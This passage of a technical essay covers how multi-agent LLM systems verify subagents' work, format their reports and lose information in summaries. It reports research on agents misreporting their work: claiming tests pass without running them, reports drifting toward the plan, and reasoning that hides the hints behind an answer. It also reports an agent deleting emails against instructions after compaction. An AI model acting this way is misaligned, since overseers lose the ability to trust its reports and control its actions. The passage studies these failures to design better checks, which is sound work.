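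VeriMAP's checker receives the subtask's input, the requirement and the output, but not the subagent's reasoning. The subagents' prompt states this and instructs them to put everything necessary in the answer. A subagent would pass both of the Python tests for Alder if it guessed 18 per cent and filled in two volumes to match, or if it overlooked the change of units but kept its arithmetic consistent. The planner gets evidence about the conclusion without reading a report, but very little about how the subagent reached it.

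### HierSearch: filtering evidence without testing it

Another approach is to control what reaches the planner without giving a verdict on the subagents' work. In *HierSearch* (2025), Tan, Dou and colleagues describe a planner with two search subagents, one for a private document collection and one for the web. They found that passing whole trajectories to the planner caused three problems: the planner copied the subagents' conclusions instead of reasoning independently, irrelevant search results confused it, and the subagents' false statements spread into its reasoning.

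They therefore put a filter called a knowledge refiner between the subagents and the planner. Its two steps both use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning so that a program can measure how similar two texts are.

1. After each search, the filter compares every search result with the reasoning the subagent wrote next, and keeps a fixed percentage of the most similar results.
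2. When the subagent finishes, the filter compares the remaining results with its conclusion and again keeps the most similar ones. If both subagents worked on the question, it uses both conclusions together.

The planner receives the selected evidence, with each item labelled by source, but none of the subagents' reasoning or conclusions. HiRA's planner, by contrast, gets the reasoning and the conclusion but usually not the evidence.

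Tan and colleagues say that the filter removes hallucinations, meaning statements that a model has made up. It does keep a subagent's invented statements out of the planner's context, because it passes on only search results. But it selects those results for relevance and can't check whether a web page is accurate. It may even reinforce a mistake. If the Alder subagent based its conclusion on the newspaper's rounded figure, the newspaper article would closely resemble that conclusion, and the filter might leave out the spreadsheet that contradicts it.

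Filtering the evidence gave a small but consistent benefit in their tests. Replacing the filtered evidence with full trajectories lowered the share of exactly correct answers on all six sets of questions, by 0.75 to 4.75 percentage points. The sets with the smallest and largest drops had 400 questions each, so those drops amount to 3 and 19 questions. The models had 7 billion parameters, and a larger planner might handle full trajectories better. The test also didn't compare the filter with a checked summary.

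### How well models find the first wrong step

To check a subagent's reasoning, a coordinator has to have a model read it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues measured how well recent models do this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). They collected 237 step-by-step solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. Physicists and two debating models labelled the first false step, if any, in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer despite a false step.

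Eight models then checked the solutions without access to the correct answers. On average, they flagged 62 per cent of the flawed solutions, but also 35 per cent of the sound ones. They named the exact first false step in only 26 per cent of the flawed solutions. The best checker, Fable 5, flagged 73 per cent of the flawed solutions and only 4 per cent of the sound ones. Naming the exact step is a somewhat harsh test, since pairs of human annotators in a pilot agreed on it only 43 per cent of the time.

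Giving the checkers the correct answer increased the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, their catch rate fell by 8 points, which could easily be chance in such a small group. Most of the errors in that group also did little damage, and Yeadon and colleagues found only two cases in which the argument for the answer failed in substance. Still, the pattern suggests that a checker given a trusted answer mostly checks whether the solution's answer matches it.

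Checkers did worse when given a false answer than when given none. The researchers took solutions with wrong answers and told seven checkers that each answer was known to be correct. The share of these solutions that the checkers flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when they were given no answer. Even Fable 5, a strong checker, fell from 83 to 19 per cent. In 177 cases a checker had previously found the exact false step, but in 98 of these it now passed the solution. A coordinator should therefore not tell its checker that another subagent or the shared memory has already confirmed a figure.

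Conversely, when the researchers supplied a false answer alongside a sound solution, flags rose by 58 points, and 83 per cent of the new flags were for a particular step in the middle of the reasoning. So a specific flag from a checker isn't proof of an error, and a subagent that retries in response may break correct work.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is more helpful for choosing and configuring a checker, although the models it tests are about a year older. Human experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems, and 29 models tried to find the first error in each solution. A model scores high only if it both passes sound solutions and locates errors in flawed ones. GPT-5 scored 69.7 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model from the same series as HiRA's coordinator, scored 16.4. The weak models failed mostly by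 marking nearly every step as correct, so HiRA's coordinator would probably pass a lot of flawed reasoning if it were simply given a checking prompt.

More reasoning improved the checking. On the related task of marking every step, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely changed its score. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the first error more reliably when the prompt required a verdict on every step, but some weaker models got worse, so Pandit and colleagues advise testing the model in question with and without that requirement.

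Three of the models checked their own solutions, and the share of steps they judged accurately was generally higher than the share they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have been right only about the correct ones, so these models detected some of their own errors.

Stronger subagents' mistakes can be harder for a checker to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a checker can reject fairly easily. Strong models carry an early mistake through consistently, producing a well-structured but wrong solution that checkers tend to accept.

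### When the checker makes the same mistakes as the subagent

The cheapest checker is often another copy of the subagent's own model, but it is more likely than a different model to miss the subagent's errors. *Verification Mirage* found that all six models it tested accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even though they weren't told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each model was in general and how easy each model's errors were to accept, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when it was the model's own. A model that would accept another model's wrong answer half the time would therefore accept a comparable one of its own between 70 and 90 per cent of the time.

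Retries do little to fix this. Jin, Zhao and colleagues had each model revise its answers over five rounds, using its own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the question set, between 67 and 96 per cent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the model. At most 6 per cent ended up corrected. The researchers tested small models on medical images, which they found harder to verify than everyday ones, so the rates are probably worse than they would be in a text-based system.

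*Hard2Verify* provides weaker evidence of the same effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

A checker from a different developer than the subagent's model is better than one from the same developer, but its errors are still not independent of the subagent's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. A designer who picks the two best models available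 from different companies therefore gets a less independent check than they might expect.

Repeated verdicts can have the same problem. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines an answer checker that judged eight answers by one small model to the same question. The checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within each group of eight. The standard formula for the effective number of independent samples gives

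$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{8}{1 + (8-1) \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

Because the verdicts were correlated, eight of them gave less information about the checker's errors than two independent verdicts would. The correlation was close to zero when answers differed from the expected form only in simple formatting, and highest when the checker had to interpret structures such as fractions and intervals.

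To illustrate the effect on a second check, suppose a system handles 1,000 subtasks like Alder and the subagents get 100 of them wrong. In earlier tests, the checker caught 80 per cent of another model's mistakes, so the designer expects one check to leave 20 errors and a second to leave 4.

But 40 of the 100 errors have the same cause. The subagents miss a change of units mentioned in a spreadsheet footnote, and the checker misses it too because it runs on the same model. The first check catches 80 per cent of the other 60 errors, leaving 12, and the second reduces those to about 2. Both checks miss all 40 unit errors, so about 42 errors get through marked as having passed twice, ten times as many as the designer expected.

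More checks by the same model would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining errors are ones it can't detect. A three-line program that compares the recorded units for the two years could catch all 40, if it read the units from the spreadsheet rather than the subagent's output. The designer's estimate was wrong because it was based on another model's mistakes, so it is safer to test a checker on errors made by the system's own subagents, along with errors deliberately inserted into their trajectories.

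### Matching the check to the subtask

A single system will usually need several kinds of check, since a planner may ask for a calculation in one subtask and a literature search in the next. Some of the pairings below follow from the results above, while the one for exhaustive searches is more a matter of judgement. Where a subtask allows two checks, running the program first makes sense because it uses almost no compute and a model then doesn't have to read work that has already failed.

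| Type of subtask | Suitable check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation or unit conversion | A program recalculates the result from the original tool output | Wrong source data, or a wrong formula in the test |
| Writing code | The harness runs tests that the subagent can't edit, or a proof checker if there is a formal specification | Cases the tests omit, or a specification that misses what the user wanted |
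| Looking up a fact | A model compares each claim with the tool result it came from, one narrow question at a time | Errors in the source, and better sources that the subagent never opened |
| Reading an image, chart or scan | A different model looks for one deciding detail without seeing the subagent's answer | Details that both models misread |
| Finding every example of something | A different model repeats the search and a program compares the lists | Items that both searches miss |
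| A derivation or long argument | A strong reasoning model judges each step without a supplied answer | Consistent, well-written errors, and many false steps behind right answers |
| A summary or open-ended judgement | A model applies plain-language requirements that the planner wrote beforehand | Anything the requirements don't mention, and errors that the checker shares |

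## What to put in the report to the planner

Once a subagent's work has passed its check, the coordinator must decide how much of it to show the planner. Existing systems pass on anything from a bare answer to a reference to a stored file. These formats differ mainly in how much of the report a planner or program can compare with outside sources, such as the subtask, the harness's log or the original tool results.

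### Report formats in four systems

CoDA gives the planner the least information. Its executor writes notes on the documents it finds, condenses them into a result, and passes on only the result. In one worked case, the executor finds that a company called Nelvana produced the film *A Cosmic Christmas*, and the planner moves on to look for the company's headquarters. The planner can check that Nelvana is a plausible answer, but not whether the executor read the name on a page or made it up.

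Liu and colleagues tested a training reward for good notes, which are similar to the report. The executor earned the reward if its notes contained the text of the correct answer. Without the reward, the average F1 score across seven question sets fell from 0.500 to 0.452. So it seems worthwhile to train an agent to condense well, but the result doesn't favour any particular report format, because the planner received the same kind of result with and without the reward. The reward also didn't depend on whether the notes supported the answer.

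HiRA's two-part report adds an outline of the reasoning but doesn't list what the subagent left undone. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces such a list. Its planner creates each subagent on demand by choosing its instruction, context, tools and model. When a subagent finishes, another model compares its trajectory with the original task. That model's prompt requires 5 to 10 bullet points on which requirements the subagent completed and which are still missing "or not properly tested".

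Asking the model to compare the trajectory with the user's task and report what remains is better than only telling it to condense, because the task gives it a list to work through. If the user asked about ten reservoirs and the trajectory covers nine, the report should list the tenth as remaining.

On command-line tasks, AOrchestra's subagents also report a status of "done" or "partial", the steps that worked, and the failed attempts with reasons. The planner's prompt instructs it to verify a "done" status by checking whether the subagent tested each of the task's requirements, including edge cases such as a keyboard interrupt. The planner bases this check on the report, so it would probably accept a test that the subagent listed but never ran.

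The most relevant ablation in *AOrchestra* tested the context a planner gives its subagents, rather than the reports it receives from them. On 50 GAIA questions, Ruan and colleagues reported average scores of 86 per cent with no context, 84 per cent with the planner's full context and 96 per cent with a selection from it. However, their scores for each difficulty level fit 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84, 84 and 92 per cent. Selected context did best in both sets of figures, but the experiment doesn't show which kind of report works best.

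*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduces POrchestra, whose reports are easier to check. A subagent can pause at any point and send the planner a message with three parts: a status covering progress, uncertainty and obstacles; a request to change the subtask, context, tools or budget; and evidence in the form of key tool outputs. Subagents use the same format to return finished work.

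In one case, a subagent had to find the 2020 population estimate for Greenland that Wikipedia showed on 1 January 2021. After 26 searches and page visits turned up only later figures, it told the planner this and asked for access to old versions of the page. The planner gave it a code tool and instructions for querying the page history, and the next call returned 56,081.

For GAIA questions, POrchestra's prompt requires the subagent to quote relevant tool outputs verbatim and add no conclusions. If it has none, it must write "No tool output available." Because the quotations are exact, the harness can search the trajectory for them and reject the report if they're missing, without calling a model. For software tasks, the prompt requires only a summary of the changes and test outcomes.

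Feng and colleagues also come closest to testing the parts of a report separately. On GAIA2, a set of tasks in simulated email, calendar and shopping apps, they removed the status, the request or the evidence from the messages. Each removal lowered the success rate, and removing the evidence lowered it most. The paper gives the size of each drop only in a chart. Each score is the mean of two runs. If each run covered the same 128 tasks as the main tests, the standard error of a score is about three percentage points, so small differences between the parts could be due to chance.

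It is also unclear why the evidence helped. Feng and colleagues suggest that the planner needs it to judge how reliable a subagent's message is. But on GAIA2 the evidence also contains exact IDs, timestamps and message text that the planner may need for its next instruction. Losing those details could lower the success rate even if the planner treated every subagent's message as reliable.

Subagents in Anthropic's research system can avoid much of the rewriting by passing on references to stored files. Anthropic says this also saves tokens and suits structured output such as code, reports and charts, but its post gives no measurements of these benefits. The original file is the best source for a planner to check against, but a planner that doesn't open it has less information than one that receives a summary.

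The citations that another agent adds at the end help the user, but they come too late to affect which subtasks the lead agent assigns. They also show only that a source supports the claim, not that the subagent relied on that source.

None of these four sources describes an experiment that changes only the report while keeping the trajectories fixed. The specification below is therefore based mainly on which errors each field would expose.

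### Nine fields and the errors they expose

A good report gives the planner a short answer, the facts it needs to judge that answer, and links to the originals. The table shows what the fields might contain for the Alder subtask.

| Field | Entry for Alder | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The volume fell by 18 per cent from September 2015 to September 2025 | The subagent answered a different question, such as one about other years |
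| Steps the answer depends on | Read both volumes, converted the units, calculated the change | An invalid method, such as comparing April with September |
| Key intermediate values | 400 and 328 million cubic metres | An arithmetic slip or a mix of units |
| Coverage | Two volumes requested, two attempted, two found, none failed | A partial search that looks complete |
| Failed attempts | Two searches found nothing useful | A weak fallback source, or a dead end that the next subagent would repeat |
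| Assumptions | The 2015 figure is in the units used before 2019 | A doubtful premise that the subagent treated as fact |
| Contrary evidence | A newspaper gives a different, rounded figure | Selective use of sources |
| Confidence and its basis | High, because a program recalculated the change from the spreadsheet | A guess presented as firmly as a checked result |
| Evidence links | The tool result with the two spreadsheet rows | An invented or misquoted source |

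The report should list the steps that would change the answer if the subagent had got them wrong, in the order it took them. Each step should be specific enough to check, with months as well as years. The report should also include the intermediate values, so that the planner or a program can repeat the calculation without opening the spreadsheet.

To show coverage, the report needs four numbers: how many items the planner requested, how many the subagent attempted, how many succeeded and how many failed. The number requested has to come from the subtask, because a subagent that counts only the files it managed to list may report 37 out of 37 when the planner asked for 40. The harness can fill in some of the other numbers from its log of tool calls, which is safer than relying on a model's memory of a long run.

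Failed attempts can produce useful findings, which a report of only successful work would leave out. In a GAIA case that Ruan and colleagues describe, the question was how many of twelve Chinese zodiac figures in a museum exhibition had a visible hand. The planner began with the wrong catalogue numbers, and the first subagent reported that they belonged to unrelated artworks. The planner's next subtask included an instruction not to use those numbers. A later subagent ran out of time after finding that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves. The planner passed this finding to the next subagent and eventually gave the correct answer, 11.

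The entry for contrary evidence should distinguish between a subagent that looked and found none and one that didn't look. "None found" is more useful if the entry also describes the search. A confidence level of "high" or "90 per cent" means little by itself, because a model can write it whatever happened. The report should therefore also give the basis for the confidence level, chosen from a short list: a program confirmed the result, a primary source gives it, a secondary source gives it, or the subagent inferred it. Only the first two would normally justify "high".

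An evidence link should lead to the exact tool result and the relevant line in it, since a link to a source's home page would leave the planner to repeat the search. *Sequential subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives an example of a short machine-readable "receipt" that an agent returns with its work. Its evidence field points to specific lines in files, and another field lists the commands the agent ran so that the recipient can rerun them. Fields for status and open questions let the agent return partial work without presenting it as finished. According to the slides, repeated summarising loses source links, qualifiers and open questions first. The slides include no measurements of this, but it is a sensible reason to give such details their own fields.

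The planner may need fields that no general template includes. *Context Cartography* (Wu and Gartner, 2026) describes a failure in which one agent's summary omits distinctions that another agent needs, so the text is well formed but misleading. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. A designer can reduce the risk by having the planner state in the subtask which distinctions it needs. For example, if the subtask is to check certificates, the report has to list expired certificates separately from those the subagent could not open.

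### Two reports on the same forty certificates

Suppose a company wants to know which of its 40 suppliers have an expired safety certificate. The planner gives a subagent the list and a folder of links to the certificates. The subagent opens 37 of them and finds that two have expired. One of the other three needs a password, and two links are broken. The coordinator might summarise the work like this:

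> The subagent checked the suppliers' certificates against today's date, 1 October 2026. The certificates of Brandt Fasteners and Norcastle Paints have expired. The others it checked are valid.

Every sentence is true. But the planner requested 40 certificates, and it could easily conclude that 38 are valid and pass that on to the user. A coordinator that has to fill in the nine fields would write something like this instead:

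```json
{
  "answer": "2 of 37 certificates have expired; 3 of 40 not checked",
  "steps": ["read the expiry date in each PDF", "compared it with 2026-10-01"],
  "key_values": {
    "Brandt Fasteners": "2026-08-31",
    "Norcastle Paints": "2026-05-14"
  },
  "coverage": {"requested": 40, "attempted": 40, "succeeded": 37, "failed": 3},
  "failed_attempts": {
    "Ostrava Castings": "PDF needs a password",
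    "Pell and Sons": "link returns error 404",
    "Yilmaz Textiles": "link returns error 404"
  },
  "assumptions": ["a certificate is valid until the end of its expiry date"],
  "contrary_evidence": ["Norcastle's website mentions a renewal in June 2026"],
  "confidence": {
    "level": "high for 36, medium for Norcastle",
    "basis": "a program compared the dates"
  },
  "evidence": {
    "all dates": "run-17/dates.csv",
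    "Norcastle website": "run-17/result-52"
  }
}
```

The planner now knows that between 35 and 39 certificates are valid. It can ask the user for the password, send a subagent to find the two missing files, and have someone check whether Norcastle has a newer certificate. It doesn't need to read the other 35 certificates to do any of this.

A careful coordinator might have revealed the gap with one more sentence of prose, but the form requires it to give the numbers every time, whether or not it considers them important. The harness can also check that the numbers add up, as 37 and 3 do to 40, and send the report back if they don't.

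### When a longer report is worth its tokens

The table gives rough token counts for the certificate example. The trajectory itself would be about 60,000 tokens if each certificate took 1,500.

| Format | Approximate tokens | What the planner learns about the three unopened files |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed result, as in CoDA | 15 | Nothing |
| Prose summary | 40 | Nothing, unless the coordinator decides to mention them |
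| Completed and remaining, as in AOrchestra | 150 | Probably that three remain |
| Status, request and evidence, as in POrchestra | 250 | Probably their names and the error messages |
| Nine fields | 300 | Their number, names and problems |
| File reference, as in Anthropic's system | 20, plus 800 to read the file | Everything in the file, if the planner opens it |

The nine fields use about 260 more tokens than the prose. Ten such reports would add 2,600 tokens to the planner's context, about 2 per cent of a 128,000-token window. The model usually processes its whole context again at each step, which increases the computation. If the planner processes each report six times on average, the extra 260 tokens become about 1,560 input tokens per report.

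The UT Austin slides suggest using a second agent when the probability of an independent find, multiplied by the cost of a miss, is greater than the cost of the review. The same comparison works for extra fields. Let $p$ be the probability that the extra fields expose a problem that the planner would otherwise miss, $c$ the cost of missing it, and $k$ the cost of the fields. They are worth including when

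$$p \cdot c > k$$

If missing a problem means repeating the whole subtask, $c$ is 60,000 tokens and $k$ is 1,560. The fields then save as many tokens as they use if they expose such a problem in about one report in forty. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. If they cost five times as much, the extra 260 output tokens cost the same as 1,300 input tokens, and the threshold rises to about one report in twenty. The harm from a wrong answer may matter far more than the tokens, and then the longer report is worthwhile even if problems are much rarer.

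Real structured messages can cost more than this. In POrchestra, writing and handling them accounted for an estimated 35 per cent of the cost of a GAIA question and 9 per cent of the cost of a GAIA2 task. The system still cost less per task than AOrchestra, because planning and the subagents' own work cost less. POrchestra's subagents can also get help in the middle of a run, so the saving can't be attributed to the message format alone.

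The longer report is most useful when a subtask covers many items, the sources disagree, or the subagent had to make assumptions. For a single calculation that a program has already confirmed, the answer, the test result and a link are usually enough. For a system with hundreds of subtasks, I would lean towards putting only the answer, coverage and any problems in the planner's context, and storing the other fields in a linked file.

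### False entries and what links can do about them

The main drawback of a form is that a model can fill it in with plausible falsehoods. If a coordinator must report contrary evidence, it may write "none found" when the subagent never looked for any. It may also invent a reason for high confidence because the field requires one. A complete form can be more persuasive than a loose paragraph because it looks as if someone has worked through a checklist.

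Designers can at least make it easy to report missing information by allowing "not checked" or "not recorded" in every field, much as POrchestra's prompt allows a subagent to state that it has no tool output. The coordinator should have to fill in every field, because the planner couldn't tell whether a missing field meant there was nothing to report or the coordinator had omitted it by mistake.

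Links to the tool results are the better safeguard because they let someone check an entry. If the subagent claims that it opened all 40 certificates but only 37 file reads succeeded, a program can find the discrepancy by following the links. It can also confirm that every quotation appears in the cited tool result. These checks work only if the program reads the harness's log and the subagent can't edit that log.

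A working link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim, so someone still has to compare the two. If that is too expensive for every link, the harness can pick a few at random for a model or a person to check. When two of ten links fail to support their claims, checking three at random will catch at least one of them with probability

$$1 - \frac{\binom{8}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = 1 - \frac{56}{120} \approx 0.53$$

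That is only slightly better than a coin toss for one report, but over many reports it would reveal a coordinator that regularly cites bad evidence.

The links also have to keep working. Wu and Gartner warn that a system that compresses text without archiving the original loses it permanently. The harness should therefore save the whole trajectory before the coordinator starts writing. It should also save a copy of each web page, because the water authority may later correct its spreadsheet. The planner needs a tool for opening these files, or a checker that opens them for it.

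Links are least helpful for claims that something is absent. A claim such as "no contrary evidence" can link only to the searches that found none. To test it, a checker has to read the trajectory for conflicts the coordinator left out, or run a new search.

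## What summaries of agents' work leave out or distort

Evidence links let a planner check what a report mentions, but not what it leaves out. Some information never gets into the trajectory. More disappears when the coordinator condenses the trajectory, and what remains can change in meaning each time a model rewrites it.

### Influences the subagent never writes down

A model's written reasoning may not mention everything that affected its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it states what led to the answer, and they often test this by adding a hint to the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. When a model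 switched to the hinted answer, a second model judged whether the first model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 such switches. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. QwQ-32B, which HiRA uses for its planner and subagents, scored 56.3 per cent. Larger models weren't clearly better than smaller ones.

The rates depend heavily on the method. A different classifier, which searched for key phrases before using a panel of models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. Young cites an earlier test in which Chen and colleagues found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, a difference he attributes partly to his more explicit hints.

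Models were least likely to acknowledge the supposed earlier answer (35.5 per cent) and the professor's opinion (53.9 per cent). Subagents often receive similar information. If the planner writes that Alder "probably lost about a fifth", or the shared memory contains an earlier estimate, the subagent may settle on 18 per cent partly because of that but mention only the spreadsheet in its reasoning. Even a perfect summary of that reasoning would then give the planner an incomplete explanation.

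A coordinator that reads only the subagent's final message is likely to miss more than one that also reads the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. This gap matters most with closed models whose reasoning is encrypted, which the coordinator cannot read.

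*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this way of measuring faithfulness. It argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint while comparing answers at the end even if the hint had no influence. Its experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The objection has some force, since no explanation can list every influence. But the hints in Young's test pointed to wrong answers, so anyone trying to find out why a model went wrong would need to know about them.

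A designer can look for answers that match a figure in the subagent's instructions or memory but not mentioned in its trajectory. To test a suspicious case, the harness can remove the figure and rerun the subtask several times. If the answer usually changes, the figure probably influenced it.

### How much of the work a report mentions

The largest study of omission in agents' reports is *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (September 2026). They analysed 5,851 coding sessions from real developers, with 355,942 tool calls in total. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the harness's log of its tool calls, and its self-report, meaning its final message to the developer. They sorted the steps in all three into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands.

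They defined omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{logged actions that a claim refers to}}{\text{all logged actions}}$$

The average omission rate was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. They also measured recoverability by giving a model only the report and having it list the actions the report implied. They scored this list by how closely its count of each type of action matched the log's. The average F1 score was 0.202, which is why they say a reader recovers about a fifth of the log.

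Both results are largely due to how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a report with four claims could cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7 per cent. Even a claim such as "renamed the function in twelve files" would count as one action. A reader who listed four correct actions out of 59 would have an F1 score of $2 \times 4 / (4 + 59)$, or 0.13. Neither result measures whether the agents chose the right things to include.

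Leaving out routine actions is often right, since neither a developer nor a planner needs to hear about thirty file searches. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a high rate is a poor warning sign by itself. The rate may also be different for a coordinator, which summarises another agent's work for a planner.

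Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the plan when the agent does something else. Let $P$ be the sequence of planned action types, $L$ the logged sequence and $R$ the sequence in the report. Their two measures are

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}, \qquad \text{repair} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Here $\mathrm{LCS}$ is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The vertical bars give the length of a sequence. Repair is positive when the report matches the plan better than it matches the log.

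Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and makes two edits but never runs the tests, then reports that it did all three planned steps. Divergence is the share of planned steps missing from the log, which is 1/3 here. Repair is the share of reported steps that fit the plan minus the share that fit the log, so it is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$.

Median repair was zero, and only 38.7 per cent of reports fitted the plan better than they fitted the log. But repair rose as agents diverged further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The typical report was closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, but closer to the plan when they departed furthest from it.

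Some of this correlation may arise because both measures use the log. For example, if the log contains no commands, a plan and a report that both mention running tests will raise both divergence and repair. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences, and the result hardly changed, but this doesn't remove the measures' shared dependence on the log.

The study also used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether the log supported claims that simple rules couldn't match to it, but this check failed validation. A human coder judged 99 of these claims without seeing the model's verdicts and found 63 unsupported. The model had accepted 37 of those 63. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3 per cent of all claims were unsupported. They kept the omission results because a model that accepted too much could only make the reports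 look more complete.

In one case the human coder marked as unsupported, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through test files but never running a test. In another, an agent reported pushing its changes to a remote repository, but the log contained no such command. A program can catch many cases like these by looking for the action the claim depends on, such as a test command before "tests pass".

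### Rules, failures and weak summarisers

Some omissions do much more harm than others. The best evidence on which details summaries omit comes from context compaction, in which a harness replaces most of an agent's history with a summary so that the agent can continue. The reader is usually the same agent rather than a planner, but the writing task is similar.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, extracted 269 user requirements from 44 real coding sessions and checked whether they survived the next summary. The summaries dropped 19 per cent of them. They dropped 6.2 per cent of the requirements for features, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue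 without these instructions, although not correctly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. They added instructions such as "don't act until I tell you to" to long conversations and agent trajectories, and the summaries and other shortened versions kept only 17 per cent of them on average. Many of these long texts were several conversations joined together, which may have made the added instructions seem unimportant. However, no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of the constraints already in a set of real coding tasks, so the artificial texts probably don't fully explain the losses. The studies also used different models and summarising prompts.

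An agent may break an instruction that a summary of its history leaves out. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any without permission. It deleted none in 100 sessions before its history was summarised. When they told it to continue afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so an agent may break an instruction even when it has it.

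For Alder, the planner might forbid the use of press figures. If the subagent breaks this rule and the report doesn't mention the rule, the planner has no sign of the breach. If the harness starts a second attempt from a summary of the first, the new subagent may never receive the rule. Wang and colleagues got much better results by extracting constraints into a separate list and attaching it to the summary, which kept over 90 per cent of the added instructions. A coordinator's job is easier because the subtask already contains the rules, so the harness can copy them word for word and require an entry for each one.

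Summaries may also leave out failed attempts, partly because summarisers aren't prompted to include them. The handoff prompt in *RECAP* (2026) tells the model to be concise and to cover progress, decisions, constraints, observations and next steps, but it has no separate item for failures or doubts. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that a summariser has to judge what is important at that moment, and its choice may not match what the next agent needs. A report that mentions no failures after a long run is therefore suspicious if the log contains error messages or repeated searches.

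Longer trajectories make these judgements harder. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), the length and content of models' summaries become harder to predict as the context grows. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, summaries kept about 90 per cent of the instructions when the context was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer at 100,000. This is a good reason to keep subtasks small and summarise each one separately.

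The choice of summariser matters too. Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries for three stronger agents that were reproducing research papers. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed within the margin of error. Removing the reasoning before summarising also lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43, but didn't hurt the other two. These tests covered only three papers with two runs each, so the exact drops are uncertain. Still, a designer who wants to save money with a small coordinator should test it with the subagents whose work it will summarise.

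### Broader claims and tidier stories

A summary can keep a finding but omit the conditions that limit it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. One text reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the time limit.

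In one study of model-written summaries, a conclusion counted as broad if it applied to a whole category instead of the people studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised those abstracts, between 46 and 93 of each model's summaries had one, depending on the prompt. In a separate comparison of article summaries, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for models as for expert human writers.

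This standard is strict, since changing "was" to "is" can be enough to fail it, and that change is often harmless. The models tested date from March 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. Claude models did best, and their summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals.

Warning models in the prompt against introducing inaccuracies didn't reliably reduce the number of broad conclusions in their summaries. The number rose from 46 to 87 in DeepSeek's 100 summaries, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, the temperature HiRA uses.

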